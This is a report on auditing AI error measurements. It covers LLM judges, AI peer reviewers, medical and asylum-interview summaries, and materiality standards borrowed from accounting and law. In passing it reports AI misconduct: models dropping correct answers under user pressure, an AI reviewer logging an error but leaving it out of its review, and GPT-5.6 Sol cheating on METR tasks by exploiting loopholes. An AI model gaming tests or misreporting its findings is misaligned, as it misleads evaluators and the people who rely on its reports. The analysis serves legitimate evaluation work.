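In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether two small models would abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objected. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. A program then searched the judge's reply for these labels, starting with CORRECT. Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every INCORRECT as CORRECT.

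In the pilot run, the program counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted, none incorrect and none unclear. It also reported that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had answered every question correctly before the user objected. Aamir and Bin Adil knew this was impossible because they had read conversations in which the model settled on a wrong answer. They corrected the program and regraded the saved conversations.

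In the full experiment, Qwen changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases. The faulty program would have reported 0%, so the study would have concluded that Qwen never does this.

The researchers used an AI judge because simpler software had made a similar error. That software looked for the correct answer anywhere in the model's reply, so it accepted "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the correct answer was Mars. Its estimate of how often the models gave way was too low by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama-3.2-1B.

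A fault that affects only some replies would be harder to notice, because the totals would look plausible. Before using such a program, an auditor should test it on examples of every possible verdict, including some surrounded by extra text. After the run, the auditor should compare a random sample of the recorded verdicts with the judge's replies, as Basu and Chakraborty's trouble with category names also suggests.

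### AI peer review

Researchers have tested AI peer reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers and counting how many the reviews mention. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that criticised almost everything could have scored well.

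*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested three leading models on 357 errors in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. The models received the same prompt, but their detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points. A journal can therefore learn little about the AI reviewer it uses from an average across models.

An AI reviewer can fail to report a seeded error even if it read the paper correctly. It may not have noticed that a calculation was wrong, or it may have noticed but not reported it. *ProReviewer* (2026) gave AI reviewers 115 papers with one seeded error each, and the best system reported only 27% of the errors. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

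*HalluPeer* (2026) uses a definition closer to misreading. It counts a claim in a review as a hallucination if the submitted paper doesn't support it or contradicts it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a clear example of this, in which AI reviewers described figures they hadn't been given. When the researchers provided the figures, the reviewers gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors. Changing the author's identity had little effect, so bias towards particular authors can't explain much of the reviewers' poor performance in that study.

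### Judges that read agents' transcripts

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as booking a flight on a website. The judge has to decide whether the agent succeeded by reading its transcript, which may contain hundreds of steps and screenshots.

Some transcripts are too large for the judge to receive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, sent each transcript to the judge in a single request. Several models returned errors because the request was too big, had too many images or exceeded the context window. If a program counts such an error as a failed task, it records a limit of the judge as a failure by the agent.

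When the judge does receive the transcript, its agreement with people can look better than it is. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether each of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 transcripts. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of the decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54. These figures imply about 74% agreement by chance alone, probably because most kinds of error are absent from most transcripts.

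The two annotators agreed with each other about as often as the judge agreed with them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators watched recordings of 931 tasks performed on phones, and any two of them gave the same verdict on success 88.4% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases that competent people would dispute, and a clearer marking guide might resolve them.

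*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports much higher agreement for a GPT-4.1 judge, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. The researchers gave the judge notes on what each step of a task required, which probably helped. But the test for one agent covered only 73 steps, and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

Judges may do worse on live systems, where nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored conversations between customers and a company's agents. The judge caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns.

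### How small errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a company wants to choose between two models. Model A fails 10% of its tasks and model B fails 8%, so B is better. An AI judge grades 1,000 tasks from each. It catches 90% of the failures of both models, but it wrongly marks 2% of A's successes and 6% of B's as failures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 80 |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 90 | 72 |
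| Good work that the judge wrongly fails | 18 | 55 |
| Total the judge reports | 108 | 127 |
| Reported failure rate | 10.8% | 12.7% |

The company would choose A, the worse model. The judge graded 97.2% of A's work and 93.7% of B's correctly, so a buyer who asked only about the judge's accuracy would have little reason to doubt the ranking.

Misreading could easily produce a difference of this kind. If B writes longer transcripts, the judge might more often overlook a step that B completed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so an evaluator can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. The argument is mathematical, and the paper leaves testing the effect of transcript length on live judges to future work.

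A judge can distort a ranking even if its errors balance overall. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the judge disagreed with people on 148 criteria and was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. These errors nearly cancel in a single total, but they would favour one agent if it received most of the lenient verdicts.

### Correcting the reported rate

The formula that corrects a checker's share of flagged claims also works for a judge's failure rate. Let *S* be the judge's sensitivity, *f* the share of good work that it wrongly fails (1 minus its specificity), and *t* the true failure rate. The reported rate *r* combines the failures that the judge catches with the good work that it wrongly fails:

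*r* = *St* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*S* − *f*)

For A, this is (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 10%, and for B it is (0.1272 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06), or 8%, which restores the correct ranking.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper of 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. It depends on several assumptions:

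- The human grades used to measure *S* and *f* are correct.
- *S* and *f* are the same in the human-graded sample as in the rest of the work.
- *S* is greater than *f*, so the judge does better than guessing.

The second assumption fails if the company uses the same error rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the assumption that makes such reuse valid "judge invariance". If the company measured the rates only on A's work, the formula would give 10% for A and 12.2% for B, so A would still appear better. Using one pair of rates for both models can never change their order, because the formula turns a higher reported rate into a higher corrected rate.

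The company therefore needs people to grade a sample of each model's work, and a small sample may not be enough. If people check 200 good outputs from each model, uncertainty about the two values of *f* alone gives a margin of about ±4 points on the difference between the corrected rates. The true difference is only 2 points. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 850 good outputs from each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the human grading that shortens it.

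The estimate also becomes unstable when *S* and *f* are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. If the judge reports no failures, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, *r* is zero and the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity. Only human grading can then show how many failures there were.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether 65,704 pairs of comments from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With these error rates, if it called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be about 8%. The paper acknowledges that the correction assumes GPT-5.4's error rates were the same across the full set.

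When nobody has measured the error rates for each model, reporting a range is more honest. If the company knows only that *f* lies between 2% and 6%, A's true failure rate could be from 5.7% to 10%, and B's from 8% to 12.2%. The ranges overlap, so the judge's results can't establish which model is better. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* similarly recommends that evaluators report a set of possible ranks when they can't justify a single order.

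### A scoring choice that changed a result

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same transcripts without misreading any of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that cheating here meant breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, and that METR normally counts such runs as failures. R&D World gives the estimates under three rules:

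| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Leaving out the cheating runs isn't a reliable compromise, because it removes the data for several long tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

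A judge could misread a transcript when deciding whether the model had cheated. Even if it identified every cheating run correctly, METR would still have to choose how to score them. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring what the model achieves within the rules. Counting them as successes may overstate its ability, because exploiting a loophole can be much easier than doing the task. If two evaluators publish 11.3 and 270 hours for the same model, an auditor should compare their scoring rules before looking for a misreading.

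## When an error is material

An error is *material* if it is important enough, under a stated standard, to require correction or invalidate the conclusion. The auditor has to choose that standard, and the same error can be material under one reasonable standard but not under another.

Researchers who study AI errors mostly count and classify them. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) object that the usual categories describe only how a text relates to a reference. A false claim that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the reader acts on. Their own scale is a questionnaire about how reliable a model seems to its users, so it doesn't settle which errors matter. Doulcet and colleagues' severity policy for document parsers comes closer, but it covers only parsing errors and lets each user change the levels. For a more general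 standard, an auditor can borrow from a field where people have debated materiality for longer.

### Accounts and shareholder votes

Financial auditors can't check every figure in a company's accounts, so they decide at the planning stage how large an error must be to matter. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British version of an international standard, misstatements, including omissions, are generally material if they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users base on the accounts. Auditors often start from a percentage, such as 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer.

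The percentage is only a starting point. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), written by staff at the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considers a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. It rejects the argument that anything under 5% is automatically immaterial. A small error can matter if, for example, it makes a loss look like a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement or earns the managers a bonus. According to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024), experts thought the bulletin had held up well after 25 years.

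Small errors in text can also be serious. A system that drops "not" from "did not reduce pain" changes one word in a report of several thousand but reverses the finding. An auditor who adopts the SEC staff's approach is borrowing an idea rather than applying a rule, because the staff didn't intend the bulletin as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts (Federal Register, 1999).

The SEC staff took their definition partly from the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC, arranged to buy the rest of the business, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal. A shareholder, Northway, sued over what the statement had left out. The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court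 thought this standard was too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the missing fact would have carried real weight, given the "total mix" of information the shareholders had, but didn't have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

The statement left out that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National held a 34% stake and had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. Given this total mix of information, the Court ruled against Northway on this point and wouldn't call the omission material without a trial.

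Another dispute concerned the price. The statement mentioned a "substantial premium", and the market prices printed in it implied that owners of TSC's common stock were getting 22% more than their shares were worth. But the bank advising TSC had valued part of the payment, warrants to buy National's shares, at about $3.50 each instead of the market price of $5.25. Using the bank's value, the appeals court calculated a premium of only 2%. The companies also used that value, but with share prices from a month earlier, and got 14%. Although everyone had the same documents and could do the same arithmetic, whether omitting the bank's valuation mattered was still open to argument, and the Supreme Court left that question for a trial.

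### Courts and journals

English courts can set aside some decisions that rest on a mistake of fact. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department etc* (2004), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal accepted that a mistake of fact that causes unfairness can be a ground of appeal by itself, at least in some kinds of case. The person appealing has to meet four conditions:

1. The tribunal was mistaken about an existing fact, or about whether evidence was available.
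2. The fact or evidence is uncontentious and objectively verifiable.
3. The person appealing, and their advisers, were not responsible for the mistake.
4. The mistake played a "material (not necessarily decisive)" part in the tribunal's reasoning.

These conditions could apply to AI summaries of asylum interviews. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports on an opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, in which barristers warn that inaccurate summaries could lead to "material errors of fact".

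Suppose an applicant told her interviewer that the police had arrested her on a particular date, but the summary leaves out the date and the official rejects her claim as vague. The transcript proves that she gave a date, but not that the arrest happened. She can hardly be responsible for a summary she never saw. The fourth condition would be the hardest to meet, because the official's written reasons may not show how much the summary influenced the decision.

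American criminal courts use two tests that differ in who has to prove what. A defendant whose lawyer did incompetent work has to show a reasonable probability that the result would otherwise have been different. The US Supreme Court explained in Strickland v. Washington (1984) that this probability can be below 50%, as long as it is enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. For many other violations of a defendant's constitutional rights at trial, the prosecution has to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict, under Chapman v. California (1967). If the prosecution shows this, lawyers call the error *harmless*.

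Scientific journals generally publish a correction if part of a paper is wrong but its findings are still reliable, and retract the paper if the findings are unreliable. An error can therefore be important enough to correct without invalidating the conclusion.

### Four tests

These standards, together with the grades of harm used in medicine, suggest four tests for a misreading:

- *Changed conclusion*: the system would probably have reached a different conclusion if it had read the source correctly.
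- *Possible change*: there is a realistic chance, which can be below 50%, that a correct reading would have changed the conclusion.
- *Reasonable reader*: a reasonable person making the decision would consider the error important, even if it would not change the decision.
- *Expected harm*: the probability of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds a stated limit.

The standard for retraction is closest to the changed-conclusion test, and Strickland is closest to the possible-change test. The rule in TSC is a reasonable-reader test. Legal and publishing rules don't always match these tests exactly. Under the English rule, for example, the court considers the mistake's part in the reasoning rather than the probability of another outcome.

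The changed-conclusion test can use the results of a repair test. The system recommended the drug to the 72-year-old in 82% of runs when its summary omitted the result for older patients, and in 24% after the correction. The chance that a recommendation to her depended on the omission was therefore at least 71%. This is more than half, so the error is material under the changed-conclusion test. It is also material under a possible-change test with a limit of, say, 10%. Her doctor would want to know the missing result.

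Expected harm takes more work. Suppose that 2 of the 35 older patients who took the drug in the trial had a side effect that made them ill for 20 days, and that nobody on the placebo did. An older patient who takes the drug can then expect 2/35 × 20, or about 1.14 days of illness. The omission raised the chance of a recommendation by 58 percentage points. If doctors follow four in five of the system's recommendations, the expected harm is

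0.58 × 0.80 × 1.14 ≈ 0.53 days of illness

The calculation ignores the drug's 0.2-point benefit, which doctors consider too small to justify a prescription. If the clinic's limit is 0.25 days per patient, the error is material under this test too.

All four tests agree in this case. They also agree in the first of the three variants below, but not in the other two:

The summary gives the results for both age groups correctly but dates the trial to 2021 instead of 2020. This error doesn't change the system's advice or matter to the doctor. It would matter if the manufacturer had changed the drug's formula at the start of 2021, because the doctor would then wrongly take the trial as evidence about the new version.

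**An omitted caveat.** The patient is 40, and the summary correctly reports a reduction of 1.8 points for her age group but omits that the trial lasted only six weeks. The system recommends the drug in nearly every run, with or without this caveat. But a doctor who expects the patient to take the drug for years would want to know about it, if only to arrange a check-up. If six in ten doctors would have arranged one after reading the caveat, and a check-up prevents 0.1 days of illness on average, the expected harm from the omission is 0.06 days of illness.

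**Many small errors in one direction can add up.** Another patient, aged 40, has mild pain, so the decision is close. The summary rounds 1.8 points up to 2, describes common headaches as "occasional" and makes several similar errors, all in the drug's favour. Correcting any one of them makes no measurable difference, but correcting them all reduces the recommendations from 140 in 200 runs (70%) to 108 (54%). The chance that this patient's recommendation depended on the errors is at least 16/70, or 23%. If side effects are as common in younger patients, the expected harm is 0.16 × 0.80 × 1.14, or about 0.15 days, before counting any relief from pain.

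| Error | Changed conclusion | Possible change | Reasonable reader | Expected harm over 0.25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing result, patient of 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong date | No | No | No | No |
| Omitted caveat, same recommendation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small errors, taken together | Not shown | Yes | Yes | No |

In these four cases, an auditor who used only the changed-conclusion test would report one material error, while an auditor who used the reasonable-reader test would report three.

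### What each test gets wrong

An auditor can measure the result of the changed-conclusion test, which also identifies the patients whose treatment a doctor needs to reconsider. But the test doesn't count errors that happened to do no damage. The phrase "reduces pain in adults" is a material error if the next patient is 72 but not if the patient is 40, although the system made the same mistake. A clinic that counted only changed conclusions could see its error rate fall in a month when it treated mostly young people.

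It can also be hard to prove that an error changed a decision. In TSC, the US Supreme Court said nobody can be certain whether shareholders would have approved a deal if they had known everything. It resolved such doubts in favour of the shareholders, partly because the managers controlled what went into the proxy statement.

Defenders of the test can answer that an organisation doesn't have to ignore the errors it calls immaterial. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires financial auditors to record every misstatement they find unless it is "clearly trivial", and to ask managers to correct all the recorded ones. An error must be much smaller to count as "clearly trivial" than to count as "not material", and an auditor who is in doubt has to record it. A clinic could likewise use changed conclusions to decide which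 patients to call back, and the full record to decide what to repair. This is a good answer, but it requires a second standard in addition to the test.

The possible-change test suits language models, whose answers vary from run to run. Its weakness is that almost any error could have changed something. In a case the Court of Appeal later considered, the Home Secretary claimed that a tribunal was wrong about which country a Mr and Mrs Shaheen were in at the time of alleged abuse. The appeal tribunal thought Mr Shaheen's evidence might have made a difference but couldn't be confident that it would have, and with a low enough bar, that possibility would have been sufficient.

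The US Supreme Court rejected "might" as the test for materiality, agreeing with an earlier judge that the word was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". It also feared that managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A doctor who receives 40 corrections to a two-page summary, 39 of them about dates and rounding, may well miss the one about older patients.

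The auditor can avoid this by stating a minimum probability and measuring against it, but the measurement may be inconclusive. Suppose correcting an error reduces the recommendations from 120 in 200 runs to 108 in 200. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 16. If the limit is a shift of 10 points, the data are consistent with either verdict, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A patient who had to prove that the error mattered would fail, and so would a supplier who had to prove that it was harmless, as American prosecutors often must. The clinic should therefore assign the burden when it sets the limit. It makes sense to put it on whoever can afford another thousand runs to narrow the interval.

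The reasonable-reader test follows from a summary's purpose, which is to inform a decision rather than make one. Of the four tests, only this one catches the omitted caveat. But it is hard to decide who the reader is. Under ISA 320, auditors consider the common needs of users as a group and disregard the effect on particular users, whose needs vary widely. If nine in ten of a clinic's patients are under 65, a summary that describes only the younger patients serves its typical reader well, but an auditor following the standard would disregard its effect on the 72-year-old.

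As a partial remedy, the same standard requires auditors to set a lower limit for any part of the accounts where smaller errors could influence users, such as the pay of senior managers. A clinic could do the same for any group of patients whose results a trial reports separately. If the system writes a summary for one patient, the reader is the doctor treating that patient, so there is no need to imagine a typical reader.

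The expected-harm test can catch errors that the other tests miss because it counts even a small chance of terrible harm. Suppose a misread allergy creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a patient who would otherwise have lived ten more years. The chance of a different outcome is tiny, but the expected loss is 3.65 days (3,650 days divided by 1,000), almost 15 times the clinic's limit.

These numbers are rough estimates. Two cases in 35 patients give a side-effect rate of 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 19%. The expected harm for the 72-year-old could therefore be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.8 days, and the verdict changes if the true rate is below 2.7%. Converting deaths and headaches into the same unit also requires judging how much each matters, and many patients would dispute that judgement.

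But a doctor who decides by instinct that an error is harmless makes the same guesses without writing them down. A written calculation at least lets someone else find the weak estimate, which here is the side-effect rate. The clinic can also set a separate limit on the chance of death or permanent injury, so that nobody has to express those harms in days of illness.

### Small errors that add up

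An auditor who judges errors one at a time can easily overlook their direction. Suppose a summary contains 16 errors, each shifts the share of runs that recommend the drug by one percentage point, and their effects add up. If all the errors favour the drug, the total shift is 16 points. If each is equally likely to favour the drug or count against it, they partly cancel, and the total shift is typically about √16, or 4 points.

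The auditor can test for a pattern without running the system again by noting which way each error leans. If at least 14 of the 16 errors lean the same way, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since 16 coin tosses split that unevenly only about 0.4% of the time. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2025 often broadened the findings of scientific abstracts and seldom narrowed them, which suggests that such patterns are common.

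Financial auditors set a working limit, called *performance materiality*, below the limit for the accounts as a whole, to leave room for small errors that add up and for errors they don't find. An AI auditor needs a similar margin, because a checker that misses half the errors will miss about half of their combined effect. If the clinic accepts a total shift of 10 points, the total shift from the errors found might have to stay below 5.

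The SEC staff recommend judging each misstatement separately and then all of them together, and they add that one material misstatement can't excuse another. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but the accounts are still misleading. The errors also offset each other in the earlier example, where a summary exaggerated the drug's benefit for older patients and invented a risk of bleeding, and the system still correctly advised against the drug. The two errors together are immaterial under the changed-conclusion test, but both are material under the SEC staff's approach. The SEC staff's approach is better here, because anyone who later corrected only the invented risk would get the wrong advice.

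Errors can also accumulate across documents. An expected harm of 0.15 days is below the clinic's limit for one patient, but if the same slips affect the summaries for 1,000 similar patients, the total is about 150 days. The clinic should therefore specify whether its limit applies to each patient or to the whole system. The Financial Reporting Council tells auditors to consider whether errors are "persistent or pervasive", and to look for more errors if one resulted from a failure of the company's controls. A language model's misreading is rarely isolated, since the same model and prompt will process the next document too.

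An error below every limit may still be worth correcting. American companies have a separate duty to keep accurate books, and the SEC staff list the cost of correction among the considerations for judging whether leaving a small error in place is reasonable. Companies needn't spend heavily to remove trivial errors, but leaving one in is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it costs little. Similarly, if adding one line to a prompt would stop a system from rounding in a drug's favour, the operator has no good reason to leave the errors in, however small.

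### How doctors grade the harm

Studies of medical summarisation by AI seldom examine how much harm errors could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 in which only one analysed the risk to patients.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, did grade the harm. They had the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the notes of 100 patients sent home from a San Francisco emergency department. Two junior doctors independently compared each summary with its note. GPT-4's summaries contradicted the note in 10% of cases, added something that wasn't in it in 42%, and omitted relevant information in 47%. Only a third had none of these errors.

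An experienced emergency physician then scored every error in GPT-4's summaries for the harm it could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). A score of 1 meant distress or inconvenience, 2 possible extra treatment, 3 temporary harm and 4 permanent harm. The average score was 0.57. Contradictions averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and additions 0.42, so invented content, the most conspicuous kind of AI error, was the least harmful on average.

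Three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. The third scored 6 and involved a note that had a passage blacked out for privacy in the researchers' copy. GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", but the patient had a migraine. Filling in blacked-out text was the most common kind of addition, with 15 instances, and a hospital would avoid it by giving the model complete notes. GPT-4 would therefore probably invent things less often in normal use than it did in the study, and with a complete note it might not have made the worst error.

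The average of 0.57 is a poor basis for deciding whether the system is safe. Suppose one summariser makes eight errors, of which seven are harmless and one could be fatal, for an average of 7/8, or 0.88. Another makes eight errors that could each cause mild anxiety, for an average of 1. The second system looks more dangerous, although it is safer. The scores rank harms, but a 6 isn't three times as bad as a 2. An auditor should ask for the number of errors at each level, especially the number at 4 or higher.

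Before discussing their differences, the junior doctors agreed on 95.8% of the decisions about contradictions, 93.6% about additions and 91.9% about omissions. These figures make agreement look better than it was, because the doctors judged ten separate aspects of each visit, and two people who rarely see an error will agree most of the time even if they disagree about the errors. There is no agreement figure for severity, since one physician gave every score. Another physician might have scored the missing stroke alert as 2 or as 7. The doctors who scored summaries of transfer calls in Wrenn and colleagues' study agreed poorly, which is a reason to expect such differences.

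Other researchers have used different scales. Asgari and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework in *npj Digital Medicine* for judging the clinical safety of AI summaries. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, adapted its risk levels into a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). They had physicians mark false statements in models' answers about published case reports and rate the risk of each. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, uses only three grades, from not harmful to highly harmful.

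*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* rates patient safety for the whole note instead of for each error. The AI notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 and the physicians' notes 4.50. A high score is good on this scale, but a 4 on the scale Williams and colleagues used means possible permanent harm. A hospital can't compare two products by using published scores from different scales. It would have to give both products' errors to the same graders, without telling them which product made which error, and have at least two people grade each one.

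Williams and colleagues graded how bad the consequences of an error could be, not how likely they were, so these scores don't measure expected harm in the sense of the fourth test. A doctor who reads that a patient may have had a stroke would probably check the notes before starting treatment. The missing eye measurement got a lower score but may be more dangerous in practice, because nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to look for it.

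### Who sets the limit

Someone has to choose the limit of 0.25 days of illness, because facts about the drug or the model don't determine it. The developer, the clinic and the patient have different reasons to want it higher or lower.

The developer knows most about how the system fails, but it has a commercial interest in a high limit and doesn't know what each customer will use the summaries for. The clinic knows how it will use them, but it bought the system to save time, and a low limit would mean spending some of that time on checking. The patient bears the harm and may want every error corrected, but she is the person least likely to see the summary.

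Accounting separates these roles. The managers prepare the accounts, and an outside auditor sets the limit based on the needs of the people who will use them. If the managers refuse to correct an error, the auditor has to find out why. The auditor also has to ask them to state in writing whether they believe the uncorrected errors are immaterial, individually and together. A hospital could ask its supplier for the same statement. The supplier would then have to explain in writing why it thought the result for older patients didn't matter, and the hospital could show that explanation to a doctor.

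This separation has a gap for AI summaries. Shareholders at least receive the accounts, but according to EIN, asylum applicants don't receive the AI summaries of their interviews, and the barristers understand that nobody tells applicants that officials use AI. The barristers argue that applicants have a right to the summaries, partly because they are well placed to correct them. Unlike an official who sets a general limit for all claims, an applicant knows which date or name her claim depends on.

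The clinic should probably set the general limits, provided it does so before the audit and includes patients and independent doctors in the decision. It can also use different tests for different remedies, as journals do. An error that a reasonable doctor would want to know about calls for a corrected summary. If the error could realistically have changed the recommendation, the doctor should look at the case again. If the expected harm is over the limit, the clinic should stop using the system for that purpose until it is fixed.

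General limits will still fail some individuals, so the 72-year-old patient needs a way to challenge how they apply to her. It should be enough for her to point to the line in the trial report about people her age and ask the clinic to redo the recommendation with that line included. She shouldn't have to show that the summary was misleading for most patients, or how large the system's average error is.

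## Samples and pass marks in three public audits

A failure rate depends on which outputs the auditors examined and what they counted as a failure. In Ontario, for example, 30% of the medical note-taking products tested missed details about patients' mental health in both tests, and 85% missed them in at least one, so either figure could be reported as the failure rate. Britain's Home Office and a group of public broadcasters have also produced failure rates for AI systems, which need to be read with the same care.

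### The asylum pilot

In 2024 the Home Office tested its tool for summarising asylum interviews in two of its decision-making units. Officials who had the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. The Home Office reported that officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

Reviewers checked the quality of decisions in a *dip-sample*, a small selection taken as a spot check. A similar share passed in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality.

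Technical specialists read every summary before any official could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and officials handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot therefore compared decisions made with a specialist-approved summary to decisions made without any summary. It couldn't measure how faulty summaries affect decisions, because officials never saw the ones the specialists had caught.

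Removing the faulty summaries was right because the claims were real, but it limits what the result can support. Suppose a faulty summary raises the chance of a bad decision by 30 percentage points. If 9% of summaries are faulty and officials receive them all, the share of bad decisions rises by 2.7 percentage points. With the faulty summaries removed, as in the pilot, the rise would have been close to zero however harmful they were.

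The pilot was also too small to detect a rise of 2.7 points. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 decisions and 80% had held up in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 9 points either way. They checked only a dip-sample, so the interval must have been wider.

In a parliamentary answer, Norris defended the evaluation by noting that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed to its methods. The methods were reasonable for estimating the time saved, and the Home Office itself recommended a full evaluation after deployment. Until then, outsiders can't easily get the missing information. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold requested information about the evaluation of the pilot tests.

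### 203 summaries after the rollout

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says the underlying model is GPT-4o, while Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says it is the older GPT-4. Specialists no longer read every summary. They checked 203 between April and July, and Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed.

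That leaves 19 summaries counted as neither in these figures. Any summary that failed, or that a specialist flagged, went to a second review, and the results cover 56 such summaries. Only 45 had failed, so at least 11 of the 56 were reviewed only because a specialist had flagged them. Some or all of the 19 may be flagged summaries, but the totals don't establish this.

Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. The failure rate therefore depends on how the auditor counts:

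| Method of counting | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Failures at the first review, out of all 203 | 22% |
| Failures at the first review, out of the 184 that passed or failed | 24% |
| The same failures plus all 19 unexplained summaries, out of 203 | 32% |
| Failures at the second review, out of all 203 | 15% |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners as citing the 22% and 15% figures and calling both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The 22% is clearly higher, but the 15% is less certain. If the pilot produced about 334 summaries, the 95% interval for the difference between 15% and 9% runs from roughly 0 to 12 percentage points.

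The 15% is also likely to be too low, because summaries that passed without a flag didn't get a second review. The review could therefore correct specialists who were too strict, but not those who were too lenient. If one in ten of the 139 passes had failed a second review, there would be about 44 failures in total, and the rate would return to 22%.

The rule for failing a summary changed too. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for inaccuracy or missing information. Under the Home Office rule that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. Relevance, one of the five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary can't fail for a low relevance score.

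Suppose a woman tells her interviewer about two arrests, and the summary describes the first accurately but omits the second. It would probably pass, because it is consistent with the transcript and gives an official a rough idea of the claim. The rule counts the omission only if it leads a specialist to judge the whole summary "not useful", although the form already has a score for omissions. A rule closer to the pilot's might have failed more of the 203.

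### What 45 failures in 203 can show

If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate *p* in a sample of *n* is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

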